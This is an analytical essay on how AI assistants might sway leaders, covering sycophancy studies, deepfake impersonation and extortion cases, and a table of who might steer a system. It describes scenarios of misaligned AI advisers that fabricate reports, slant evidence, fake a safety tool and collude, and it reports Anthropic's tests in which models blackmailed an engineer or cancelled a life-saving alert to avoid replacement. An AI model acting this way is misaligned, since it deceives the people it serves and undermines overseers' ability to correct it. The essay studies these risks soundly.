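*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how chatbots affect people's decisions. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum of money, how much to share with another person or what to predict for the stock market. They first reported which way they were leaning. Then they chatted with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or used no chatbot, and made their final choice.

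If agreement strengthens people's leanings, it should widen the gap between people who lean towards sharing little and people who lean towards sharing a lot. Suppose that, without a chat, the first group gives $2 on average and the second gives $5. If the chatbot encouraged both groups, they might give $1 and $6, and the gap would grow from $3 to $5.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it offered 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet the gap between the two sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. It shrank significantly in ten of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in only one. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to widen the gap.

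Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot flattered people but also told them things they had overlooked. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to it were somewhat more accurate than those who had not. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened its tendency to bring the two sides together. This more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user, and its users ended up about as far apart as people who hadn't chatted. Sycophancy therefore influenced the choices, but even a large amount of it only offset the effect of the useful information.

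Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which is evidence against the idea that customers will push companies to make ever more flattering products. This seems to conflict with the *Science* study, whose participants preferred the agreeable AI. Both results could be right if people like some agreement but get tired of more, or if they want sympathy about a quarrel and information about an investment. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones.

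This is the best evidence that a sycophantic assistant can still improve a decision, and it should make people more cautious about assuming that one will make a president's decisions worse. But the participants had only just formed their leanings and had nothing to lose by abandoning them, while a leader may have defended a plan in public for years. The experimenters' standard opening messages also described each problem fairly to the chatbot. A leader writes her own messages and may leave out facts that count against her, such as a secret warning from her intelligence service, which the assistant can't remind her of unless she mentions it.

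### Executives and the price of Nvidia

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in the *Harvard Business Review* that year, in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chip company Nvidia one month ahead. They saw a chart of the recent price and made private forecasts, then either consulted ChatGPT or talked to their peers. The ChatGPT group was more optimistic and more overconfident than the peer group, and its forecasts were less accurate.

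The participants make this study unusually relevant, but its finding about accuracy is weaker than it looks, because 300 forecasts of one share price on one date amount to a single test. If Nvidia's shares had risen sharply that month, the optimists would have been more accurate. The effect on optimism is more informative because it doesn't depend on what the share price did. Part of the difference may come from the peers, since someone in a group is likely to point out that a price can't rise forever.

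ChatGPT's optimism about Nvidia may have come from forecasting biases rather than flattery. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested how language models forecast short-term returns from past returns and price charts. Individual stocks tend to reverse their recent moves, but the models predicted that the trends would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges for likely outcomes were too narrow. The researchers in the executives' experiment had chosen Nvidia because its price had risen so much, so a model with these biases would predict a further rise to anyone who asked, including an executive who expected a fall.

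An experiment could separate the two explanations by comparing executives who began as optimists with those who began as pessimists. A sycophantic chatbot would make the optimists more optimistic and the pessimists more pessimistic. A chatbot that extends trends would raise both groups' forecasts after a price rise and lower both after a fall. It matters to an investment committee which explanation is right, because asking the chatbot a neutral question helps only against sycophancy.

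### Assumptions returned as analysis

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, a TIME opinion article, Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". She worries more about AI reinforcing a president's existing plans than about AI having its own plan for the president.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a president believes that sanctions will make a rival government back down, and she asks an assistant how to design them. Her question already contains her assumption, so the assistant is likely to answer with a list of measures, the pressure each would create and perhaps a timetable. The answer is well organised and contains figures she didn't supply. She finishes reading more confident that sanctions will work, although she never asked whether they would.

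Suppose the president thinks it 60% likely that the rival will back down. If an independent analyst who gets such questions right three times out of four agrees with her, she should raise her estimate to about 82%. Agreement from an assistant that tends to agree with its user is much weaker evidence. If the assistant agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her estimate only to about 63%. If she trusts it as much as the analyst, she ends up 19 percentage points too confident.

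By the same arithmetic, an objection from a sycophantic assistant deserves a lot of attention. If this assistant disagrees with her, her estimate should fall from 60% to about 33%. A leader who accepts the assistant's agreement and dismisses its rare objections gives more weight to the weaker evidence.

The error can also spread to other people. If three aides put the same slanted question to the same assistant, the president may think three people have independently confirmed her view. She can also quote the answer to colleagues or the public, as President Lee did with Gemini.

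Sycophancy is better at reinforcing a leader's aims than at changing them, because a sycophantic assistant agrees with the views she already holds. The same assistant may encourage a president who favours sanctions to impose them and encourage her more cautious successor to lift them. Someone who wanted to turn either president against her own policy would need the assistant to disagree with her. Training on user approval discourages disagreement, and she would be more likely to notice it. An AI instructed to argue against a user's opinion often succeeds in experiments, but that is open persuasion and doesn't rely on sycophancy.

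An assistant that confirms a leader's aims can still change events. Leaders drop many plans because they have doubts, and an assistant that removes those doubts can turn an idea into an order. Whether this does harm depends partly on the idea. In five experiments by the political scientist Curtis Bram, local politicians and state legislators were about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance. The most willing were committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Such a leader may want reassurance that an unfair measure is justified, and the models in the *Science* study endorsed almost half of the harmful actions people described to them.

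Whether an assistant corrects a leader or only reassures her could depend on her own habits. It may tell her things that her staff are afraid to say if she gives it all the facts and asks what could go wrong. But if she describes only her side and asks for help carrying out her plan, it has little information it could use to correct her.

Bryson argues that the more powerful people are, the more important it is that they belong to a network that holds them to account. A leader's private chat with an AI assistant takes place outside any such network. If she shows colleagues only the assistant's answer, they can't tell how much of it came from her question, so she needs to show them the question too.

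## Influence through a trusted adviser that controls information

An AI assistant that works for a leader every day can influence her both by advising her and by selecting much of the information she would need to judge its advice. In a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing explains why this combination could be dangerous.

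Rushing doubts that an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks it would only need to get most people to accept something "slightly crazy", such as that a trusted colleague has turned against them.

He also makes several pessimistic assumptions. The AI outperforms humans at every task people can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster, which puts it far beyond today's systems. It tries to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because it has its own aims or because someone has trained a secret loyalty into it. He also assumes that nobody has taken precautions.

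### How the assistant gains its influence

An AI adviser would first gain trust by doing honest and useful work. Rushing lists eight things that affect what people believe, including a source's past record, the opinions of people around them, repetition, self-interest and evidence. He expects a powerful AI to benefit from almost all of them, but most of all from its record, because a politician who has often done well by following its advice has good reason to follow it again. People who actively try to verify an AI's claims would be the hardest for it to exploit, but Rushing doubts that most officials would make the effort.

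The leader receives far more than she can read, so the assistant then takes over more of her reading, choosing which items reach her and summarising the rest. It can mislead her without lying, by highlighting the evidence on one side and leaving out the other. Governments are already giving AI systems wide access to their information. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and that the department would open "all appropriate data" from military IT systems to AI. The assistant would need this kind of access, but the announcement doesn't show that leaders let software choose what they read.

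Her staff, outside experts and constituents also use AI, often the same system, so when she asks them for a second opinion, she may get the assistant's opinion again. She could rely on the assistant less, but Rushing expects leaders who do so to work more slowly and lose to rivals who don't. By this point a false claim doesn't have to be very convincing, because it reaches her in the same form as hundreds of true ones and she has no particular reason to single it out.

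His example is a politician whose AI assistant aims to make her distrust a longtime adviser. She once dismissed the assistant's concerns about an infrastructure bill. Her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, and her approval rating collapsed. The assistant spent hours helping her recover, and she learned to listen when it disagreed with her.

The AI assistant now tells the politician that her adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, her chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been in the office and leaves much of his work to his own AI. The assistant fabricates a think-tank report that describes his foreign-policy advice as consistently misguided. She receives emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demanding action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the assistant for evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest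 arguments it can find.

The politician has weaker evidence for trusting the assistant than she thinks. She remembers the infrastructure bill because ignoring the assistant went badly, but when she follows its advice, she never sees what would have happened otherwise. Its good record also comes mostly from questions whose answers she could check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience that today's systems often oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. If that is typical, a year of correct answers to routine questions is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave on a hard one.

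The lie in the example is also unusually hard to test. A loyal adviser and a disloyal one would both deny the accusation, so she learns almost nothing from the denial. Claims about public facts are easier to expose. A comment under the post mentions British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited, among their reasons, a previous visit by the Israeli team that AI had invented. Anyone could look up whether the team had come, and the local police chief apologised and resigned.

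### How often checking would catch a false claim

Suppose a minister's office independently checks a random 5% of the assistant's recommendations, and three of the year's recommendations are false. Each false one has a 95% chance of going unchecked, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The office would need to check about 21% of the recommendations for a 50% chance of catching at least one, and about 54% for a 90% chance.

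These figures hold only if a check always exposes a false claim. If it does so only half the time, the 14% falls to about 7%. Checking a claim by asking the same assistant for its reasons might expose nothing.

Few offices would check at random, however. They look harder at advice that is surprising or consequential, and advice to dismiss a longtime colleague is both. If all three false recommendations are among the most important ones, and the office checks half of those, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. An AI that could predict which recommendations the office would check might confine its false claims to minor matters, but those claims would achieve less.

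Rushing notes that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, while people may have to be vigilant all the time. That advantage holds for a few decisive lies but not for a long campaign. Even if the minister's office checked only a random 5% of claims, an AI that made 45 false ones would have a 90% chance of being caught at least once. Whether that would stop the AI depends on how the office responds. If the office drops the system after one proven lie, every lie puts all of the AI's influence at risk. But if AI systems still make honest mistakes, the minister may assume the lie was one.

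### Six reports that repeat one source

In the story of the politician, "six other sources" support the accusation, but all lead back to the same AI. Whether they should change her mind depends almost entirely on whether they are independent.

Suppose she initially puts the odds that her adviser is undermining her at 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. She then receives six reports, each three times as likely to reach her if the accusation is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 3, so together they multiply them by 729. The odds become about 36 to 1, a probability of 97%, and she would be right to believe the accusation. If all six reports repeat one source, they count as a single report. The odds are then only 3 to 20, or 13%, and he is probably loyal.

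Many real cases would fall in between. If three reports repeat one source and the other three are independent, she has four pieces of evidence, and the odds come to about 4 to 1.

Even 3 to 20 may be too high. If the AI is determined to get the adviser dismissed, it will accuse him whether or not he is disloyal. Its accusation is then no evidence of disloyalty, and the odds should stay at 1 to 20.

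Sources can come to depend on one another without anyone lying. A staff member might ask the assistant about the adviser and repeat the answer to a journalist, and the politician might then take the journalist's article as confirmation. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay about relying on other people's judgement, warns that deference causes information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others already hold it, and makes questions seem settled when they aren't. AI makes the repetition harder to notice because it can word the same claim differently each time.

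The politician would have to ask each source how they know before she could tell how many of them are independent. Her chief of staff has seen an empty office, which is only weak evidence of disloyalty, but a think tank that had an AI write its report may have no first-hand evidence at all.

### Do cautious leaders fall behind?

Rushing compares leaders who distrust AI to companies that slow themselves down by constraining their employees more. The comparison is plausible for a leader who refuses to use AI at all, but less so for one who uses it and checks the answers. If an assistant saves a minister's office 30 hours a week and the office spends six of those hours checking its answers, the office still gains 24. A rival who never checks gains all 30, but also acts on every false claim. Speed is also only one of many reasons ministers keep or lose their jobs.

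Delaying a decision to check an AI's advice does more harm when a few hours can decide the outcome, as in a military crisis or a takeover bid. It would do the most harm if the AI's reasoning became so complicated that people needed weeks to check it. The pressure to trust the AI therefore grows with its capability and the urgency of the decision, and would be weak in much of a minister's ordinary work today.

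### The comparison with human experts

One commenter under the post doubted that AI advice would be much worse than the advice governments already get. The commenter argued that technical advisers often mislead politicians, for instance by exaggerating the threats in their own field or letting political bias into their advice. Politicians also trust these advisers too much or too little, the commenter said, and democracies have still survived.

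The commenter expected similar problems from AI unless leaders became unable to understand their choices, even with help from advisers who argued against each other, and the simple default course of action was catastrophic. Leaders would then have to defer to the AI on a huge scale. On this view, the danger comes from deferring to a competent adviser, and the adviser's persuasiveness hardly matters.

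Rushing partly agreed. He replied that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, because most of its influence would come from the trust it had earned and its control over information. But he thought human advisers had done limited damage for two reasons that might not apply to AI. They had difficulty influencing many decision-makers, and the decision-makers still did nearly all of the important thinking about whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain.

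His first reason is convincing, because one assistant can sway many officials in the same direction at once. The second is less clear-cut, because leaders already leave much of their thinking to other people. A chief of staff, for example, controls information by deciding which visitors and memos reach the president. But the many other people in a president's office limit that control, because they may quarrel, resign or talk to the press. An AI would escape this check only if it replaced most of the office or most of the office relied on it.

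The objection has its own weakness, because democracy's survival is a low standard. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of intelligence about weapons that did not exist, and American democracy survived. An AI adviser could cause several errors of that size and still do no worse, by that standard, than the human advisers in the commenter's comparison.

The commenter also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Rushing had no particular guess, though he mentioned dismissing important advisers. He suggested that many decisions could add up to a catastrophe even if no single one was catastrophic. That is possible, but it makes the argument hard to test, because no single good decision would count against it.

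The two were thinking of different systems. The commenter usually considers somewhat less capable AIs, and agreed that the more capable ones in the post would probably create a strong temptation to defer to them on every strategic question, but still thought it odd to call this persuasion.

Calling this influence deference rather than persuasion affects what researchers measure. The contests with debaters and canvassers measured persuasion. To measure deference, researchers would have to follow an assistant's users for months and see whether they still notice a serious error after a long run of good advice. A system that is mediocre at debate could still get those users to accept bad advice.

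### Would a competing AI expose the falsehood?

A leader who doubts one assistant can ask another. This helps only if the second assistant doesn't make the same mistake, can see what the first left out and reports what it finds, and if the leader believes the second assistant.

Suppose two AI assistants each get 10% of a minister's hard questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of the questions. If they were trained on much of the same text, the second might be wrong on half the questions the first gets wrong. Both will then be wrong on 5%, and a minister who takes their agreement as proof will be misled up to five times as often.

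Competing products may be better at exposing a deliberate lie. If a foreign government has built a secret loyalty into one company's model, another company's model probably won't share it, unless the same government has tampered with both. The second model could still repeat the lie if it relied on documents that the first had written.

The second assistant also needs the original evidence. If the minister gives it only the first assistant's one-page summary, it can find contradictions in the summary but can't identify which objections are missing. Rushing thinks putting one AI in a position to expose another's work might take an unreasonable amount of luck and infrastructure.

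The two systems might also collude. In Steven Veld's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a misaligned American model called Agent-4 joins forces with a misaligned Chinese model because each would otherwise probably end up powerless compared with the United States. Each would like to betray the other eventually, but the alliance holds because neither can seize power alone. Even in this scenario, the two systems need a common interest, a way to communicate and a reason not to cheat. Assistants from rival companies that a minister consults separately may have none of these, though copies of the same model would probably at least share aims.

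Veld also imagines an open contest between an honest AI and a dishonest one. The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, to test each other for hidden aims. Elara-3 is honest and grows more confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has removed the most incriminating evidence from its records, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, but the president still has Agent-4 shut down. Chinese leaders already believed that the United States wanted to dominate the world, so they are drawn to the idea that Agent-4 had merely refused to serve American ambitions.

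The scenario illustrates what each side has in its favour, though it is not evidence that real systems would behave this way. The honest AI has the advantage that, as Veld puts it, "reality has no holes in it, but false stories do." The longer people question a false story, the more likely they are to find a hole. The dishonest AI benefits from time pressure, because a minister who must decide by the evening may not question the story long enough to find one.

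When two AIs disagree, a leader can also choose the answer she wanted. President Lee and his critic Na each found an answer from Gemini that suited them, and a choice of several products would make this easier. According to Rushing, a leader who sees two AIs argue might discover which of them is wrong or set up a procedure for resolving such disputes, but she might also distrust both, come to rely on a favourite, or dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake. The outcome would depend partly on whether she had decided, before hearing either side, what evidence would settle the question.

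### A fictional adviser to the American government

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. It describes in detail an AI that advises a government. The events below come from the darker of its two endings.

In October 2027, researchers at an American company called OpenBrain suspect that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

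Agent-5 controls the evidence that the committee sees. For example, it builds a tool that supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee, which had mostly decided months earlier that things were fine, gives Agent-5 more freedom.

By December, cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. Those who refuse get called luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use it outperform them. Agent-5 slants its advice, arguably plays down the case for actions against its interests, and arranges favours between politicians. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but their evidence is circumstantial. By mid-2028 the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. It convinces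 the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

AI 2027 deliberately does not claim that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. An appendix describes Agent-5's methods as ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, and suggests the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at these as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is hard to accept in full, because no typical lobbyist could fake the safety evidence or become the daily adviser of most senior officials. In the story, Agent-5 becomes their adviser largely because it is so useful and understands the technology better than its overseers. That fits the commenter's view that competence matters more than persuasion.

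A detailed story can also make a chain of events seem more likely than it is. If an outcome requires six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 12% chance of happening. Other chains could lead to a similar outcome, so this figure applies only to one path and not to the general danger.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August 2026, they and Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to roughly 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also reported misses. For example, the scenario had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign that it had.

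These comparisons of computing power, coding ability, company revenue and similar measures help estimate when an adviser as capable as Agent-5 might exist, but not whether it would have hidden aims or whether ministers would stop checking its advice. If events after the scenario's publication unfolded at 70% to 90% of the pace it describes, officials would start consulting Agent-5 between about spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of in December 2027. The authors' own forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a pause would push such dates back.

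## Impersonation and blackmail

An AI adviser like the fictional Agent-5 has to earn a leader's trust over months, but an impostor uses trust that someone else has already earned. If the minister deciding on the data centre gets a call in the prime minister's voice telling her to hold the licence, she may do so without hearing a single argument. Blackmail is a form of coercion that doesn't depend on trust, and it works if refusing looks worse to the victim than giving in. Neither method requires superpersuasion, because software that argues badly could still imitate a voice or come across a compromising email.

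Impersonation, however, works only if the target believes it and would have done what the real person asked. Suppose a finance clerk has a 50% chance of believing a fake chief financial officer and would carry out 90% of the real one's payment orders. The fraud then works about 45% of the time. If a minister also has a 50% chance of believing a fake prime minister, but only a 10% chance of dropping her main policy because the real one phoned, that fraud works 5% of the time. Even a perfect imitation would work only 90% of the time on the clerk and 10% on the minister. Impostors should therefore do best when they pose as someone powerful and approach someone junior, and the costliest known cases mostly fit that pattern.

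### Payments to false executives and officials

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people he thought were the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone on the call except him was fake, according to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that he put aside his suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud only when he later checked with the company. Hong Kong's police told the South China Morning Post that they had never seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme.

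He may have been reassured because several colleagues seemed to confirm the request. But they were all a single source, like the six reports that came from one AI. The fraudsters got a very large sum but no lasting hold over the firm. In ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, a spokeswoman said that Arup's financial stability, operations and internal systems were unaffected.

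In May 2026, scammers in Singapore imitated a head of government. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) warned that scammers seemed to be targeting business professionals who had dealt with officials. One of these professionals received messages, apparently from the Secretary to the Cabinet, requesting urgent funding because of the situation in the Straits of Hormuz. He signed a non-disclosure agreement and attended a Zoom meeting with what looked like Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. A letter apparently signed by Wong promised that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He transferred at least S$4.9 million.

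The police later obtained footage of the meeting. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), it also showed Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and supposed participants from the investment firm BlackRock. The false Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing remarks. The police noticed that the speech didn't match the speakers' lips, that all the sound came from one account and that the backgrounds were distorted. These flaws are easier to spot in a recording than during a live call. The victim discovered the fraud when he became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet, but he had already sent the money.

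The largest alleged fraud ran from 2024 to 2026. In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of taking more than $129 million by posing as chief executives and then as lawyers working on a confidential deal. According to Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), the losses included $11.6 million from a British financial technology company, nearly $7.8 million from two American hospital systems combined, $5.2 million from a pet food company and $2.7 million from a bank. Police arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September, and Cybernews' *Three suspects arrested for AI-powered impersonation scheme costing victims $129M* reports that extradition requests are pending. No court has yet ruled on the accusations.

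The Times of Israel's *3 charged, including 2 Israelis, for using AI impersonations* adds that the group targeted thousands of companies, so its success rate can be roughly estimated. The five losses above average about $5.5 million. If that is typical, $129 million implies about 24 victims, or roughly 1% of the targets if there were 2,000. If those five were the largest losses, there were more victims and the rate was higher. A fraudster can get rich with a 1% success rate, but that rate is little use to someone who needs to deceive one particular chief executive.

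Impersonation attempts are common. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited by Help Net Security, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one deepfake incident in an employee's audio call during the previous 12 months, and 36% reported one in a video call. The survey did not measure how many of these incidents succeeded. Americans lost over $893 million to scams that used AI in 2025, according to an FBI figure in The Standard's *'20 minutes of terror'*, but that total includes losses by private individuals and from other kinds of fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the misuse of AI for scams and blackmail as well documented, but says that systematic data on its prevalence and severity are limited.

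### The false Wiles and the false Rubio

Impostors have also approached powerful people directly. In May 2025, the US government was investigating messages from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The recipients included senators, governors and business leaders, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers and may have been AI-generated. Wiles told associates that someone had hacked her phone contacts, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Krebs on Security (2025). Those contacts would have given the impostor many influential people's private numbers.

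Some recipients at first took the texts for real White House requests. Others thought the messages didn't sound like Wiles, and neither the calls nor the texts came from her number. So at least some recipients recognized the fraud because they were familiar with Wiles. The impostor's purpose is unclear. The Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles* says FBI officials reportedly told the White House they did not suspect a foreign country.

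The following month, someone created an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left AI-generated voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The impostor was probably seeking access to information or accounts, according to the cable as cited in Free Malaysia Today's *Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers* (2025), a Reuters report.

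In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Matthew Lee (2025) quotes an unnamed official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The department declined to give more detail while it investigated, so outsiders don't know what exposed the impostor.

There is no public evidence that either impostor changed a political decision. But the known cases are a biased sample, because undiscovered impersonations never reach the news. Achieving the goal named in the cable could also have consequences beyond one phone call, since someone who gets into a foreign minister's account can learn how she thinks and whom she trusts, and may find material for blackmail.

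### How long an impersonation can last

A false identity is hard to maintain because the target can still talk to the real person. Suppose an impostor poses as a prime minister, and after each contact there is a 10% chance that the minister he contacted mentions it to the real prime minister or his office. The impostor then has a 90% chance of going undetected after one contact but only a 12% chance after 20 (0.9²⁰). Steering a leader for a year would take many contacts. An impostor who wants one payment, one password or one order can stop while detection is still unlikely.

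One successful attempt can still do great harm if the victim can't undo the result. Money that has passed through several accounts rarely comes back in full, and an officer who acts on a false order during a military crisis may start a conflict that admitting the mistake won't end.

*Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that an Interpol campaign in October 2026 listed the usual warning signs as pressure to act quickly, claims of an emergency, attempts to frighten, requests for secrecy and discouragement from checking with others. Several appear in the cases above. The Singapore victim received an urgent request and a non-disclosure agreement, and one of the men charged in New York allegedly had a script with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues.

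Urgency and secrecy are less useful warning signs for a minister or chief executive than for most people, because much of their genuine business involves both. A real takeover bid, for example, comes with lawyers, a deadline and a non-disclosure agreement. A more telling sign is that the caller objects when the target wants to confirm the request by calling a number she already has.

### The blackmail tests of June 2025

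The best-known evidence that an AI system might itself resort to blackmail comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, described in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025). Researchers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read internal emails, which showed that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. They also encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

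Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies and found similar behaviour. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan gives rates for only these five, so the range across all 16 may be wider. In a more extreme scenario, the models could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved an executive's life. Most of them cancelled it when he planned to replace them and had aims that conflicted with theirs. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

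The blackmail scenario was artificial too. The researchers wrote that they had deliberately limited the options and forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real office would usually offer alternatives, such as arguing against the replacement. The 96% rate therefore applies only when a model learns that someone means to replace it, holds a damaging secret about that person and has no acceptable alternative. If one office in 10,000 met all these conditions, a 96% rate would produce less than one case of blackmail per 10,000 offices.

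Some of the conditions are plausible, however. Companies replace their models often, and an assistant that handles a leader's correspondence will probably see things she wouldn't want published. Anthropic warned that companies often give AI agents specific objectives and access to large amounts of information on users' computers. The lack of alternatives is the least realistic part of the design, and it probably raised the blackmail rates a good deal.

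The tests also used a fictional engineer, so the results show that models would produce a threat but not that a real engineer would give in to it.

The rates also do not carry over to later models, which need their own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models more often distinguish between a test and real use, which makes such tests harder to interpret. A newer model that makes no threats may have become safer, or it may have recognised a famous scenario. The original results could be distorted in the opposite direction, because a model that took the emails for fiction may have made threats because the story seemed to call for them.

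### Criminals who use AI for extortion

When criminals use AI for extortion, people choose the victim and make the demand, so these cases aren't evidence of whether a model would blackmail anyone by itself. In October 2026, Mexico's security ministry announced the arrest of a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, his wife, his children and a bodyguard. The ministry, quoted in HotNews.ro's *Escrocherii realizate cu ajutorul AI de către un demnitar din Mexic*, alleges that the family posed as Supreme Court judges, governors, mayors and officials of the presidency, used AI to imitate the voices of political and business figures, and collected large sums from 2021 onwards, partly through threats and extortion.

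The ministry says they also sought government jobs and contracts for associates. This brings the case closer to control over official decisions than the payment frauds, though nobody has published a list of decisions that changed. It is also unclear how many powerful people were victims. Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) says the suspects extorted judges, governors and employees of the presidency, while the ministry says they posed as such people. If the ministry's account is complete, the suspects used the officials' voices mainly to make demands on others more believable or more frightening.

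AI can also fabricate the danger itself. The Standard reports that Liz Benz, an American insurance broker, thought she heard her 16-year-old son crying for help on the phone. The caller said that a man was holding the boy hostage and wanted cash. Benz believed it for about 20 minutes, until her son sent her a selfie from the football game he was attending. This kind of threat stops working once the victim learns the truth, but someone blackmailed over a real affair or bribe still has something to fear after checking the facts.

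### What a threat can obtain

A blackmailer's power depends on how much the victim expects giving in to help. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 70% chance that the blackmailer will publish her correspondence if she refuses to sign the licence. If she signs, she still puts the chance at 40%, because the blackmailer keeps a copy and may come back. Signing lowers the risk by only 30 percentage points. If publication would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, signing is worth $300,000 to her, before counting its drawbacks, which include the risk of prosecution.

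A blackmail victim knows she is under attack, unlike someone whose assistant has quietly slanted a summary. She can tell the police, hand the decision to a colleague, or end the blackmailer's hold by publishing the secret herself. But shame may stop her. The Standard reports that many victims of voice-cloning scams prefer to remain anonymous out of shame, and a politician may have more to lose than they do.

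Blackmail could last longer than impersonation if the victim gives in. Signing a licence under threat, for example, would give her a second secret, which might damage her more than the first. Each further concession could make it harder for her to ask for help. This is the most plausible way for a single threat to grow into lasting control, but she would have to keep choosing to stay silent as the demands increased, and the blackmailer would have to avoid being identified each time.

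An AI system that threatens its own user also gives that user a strong reason to shut it down. In Anthropic's scenario, the engineer could have replaced the model at once and reported the message. The threat would deter him only if he believed the model could still release the secret, for instance through a copy running elsewhere or an email already scheduled.

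## Who could be steering the system

Suppose the minister's AI assistant wrongly tells her that the data-centre licence carries little risk. The company that built the assistant may want the data centre approved. A foreign government may have planted the reassuring articles that the assistant found. A misaligned AI may be trying to get more computing power. Or the assistant may have learned from text that plays down such risks, in which case nobody intended to mislead her. The answer could be identical in all four cases, so she needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell them apart.

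| Possible source | Motive | Means | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or developer | Sales, lighter regulation, political aims | Hidden instructions, training | Earlier versions of the instructions, the training data, staff who saw the change |
| Outside party | A state's foreign policy, a rival's profit | Planted web pages, tailored messages, tampering with a model | The pages behind an answer, or different answers to the same question depending on who asks |
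| The AI itself | High scores, more resources, less interference | Lies, false identities, human helpers | Logs of what it did, especially when it had no sign of a test |
| Nobody | None | Errors that many systems share | The same mistake in unrelated companies' systems, whoever asks |

### How Grok's answers changed in 2025

A company can change its chatbot's answers without retraining the model, by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. xAI's Grok is the best-documented example.

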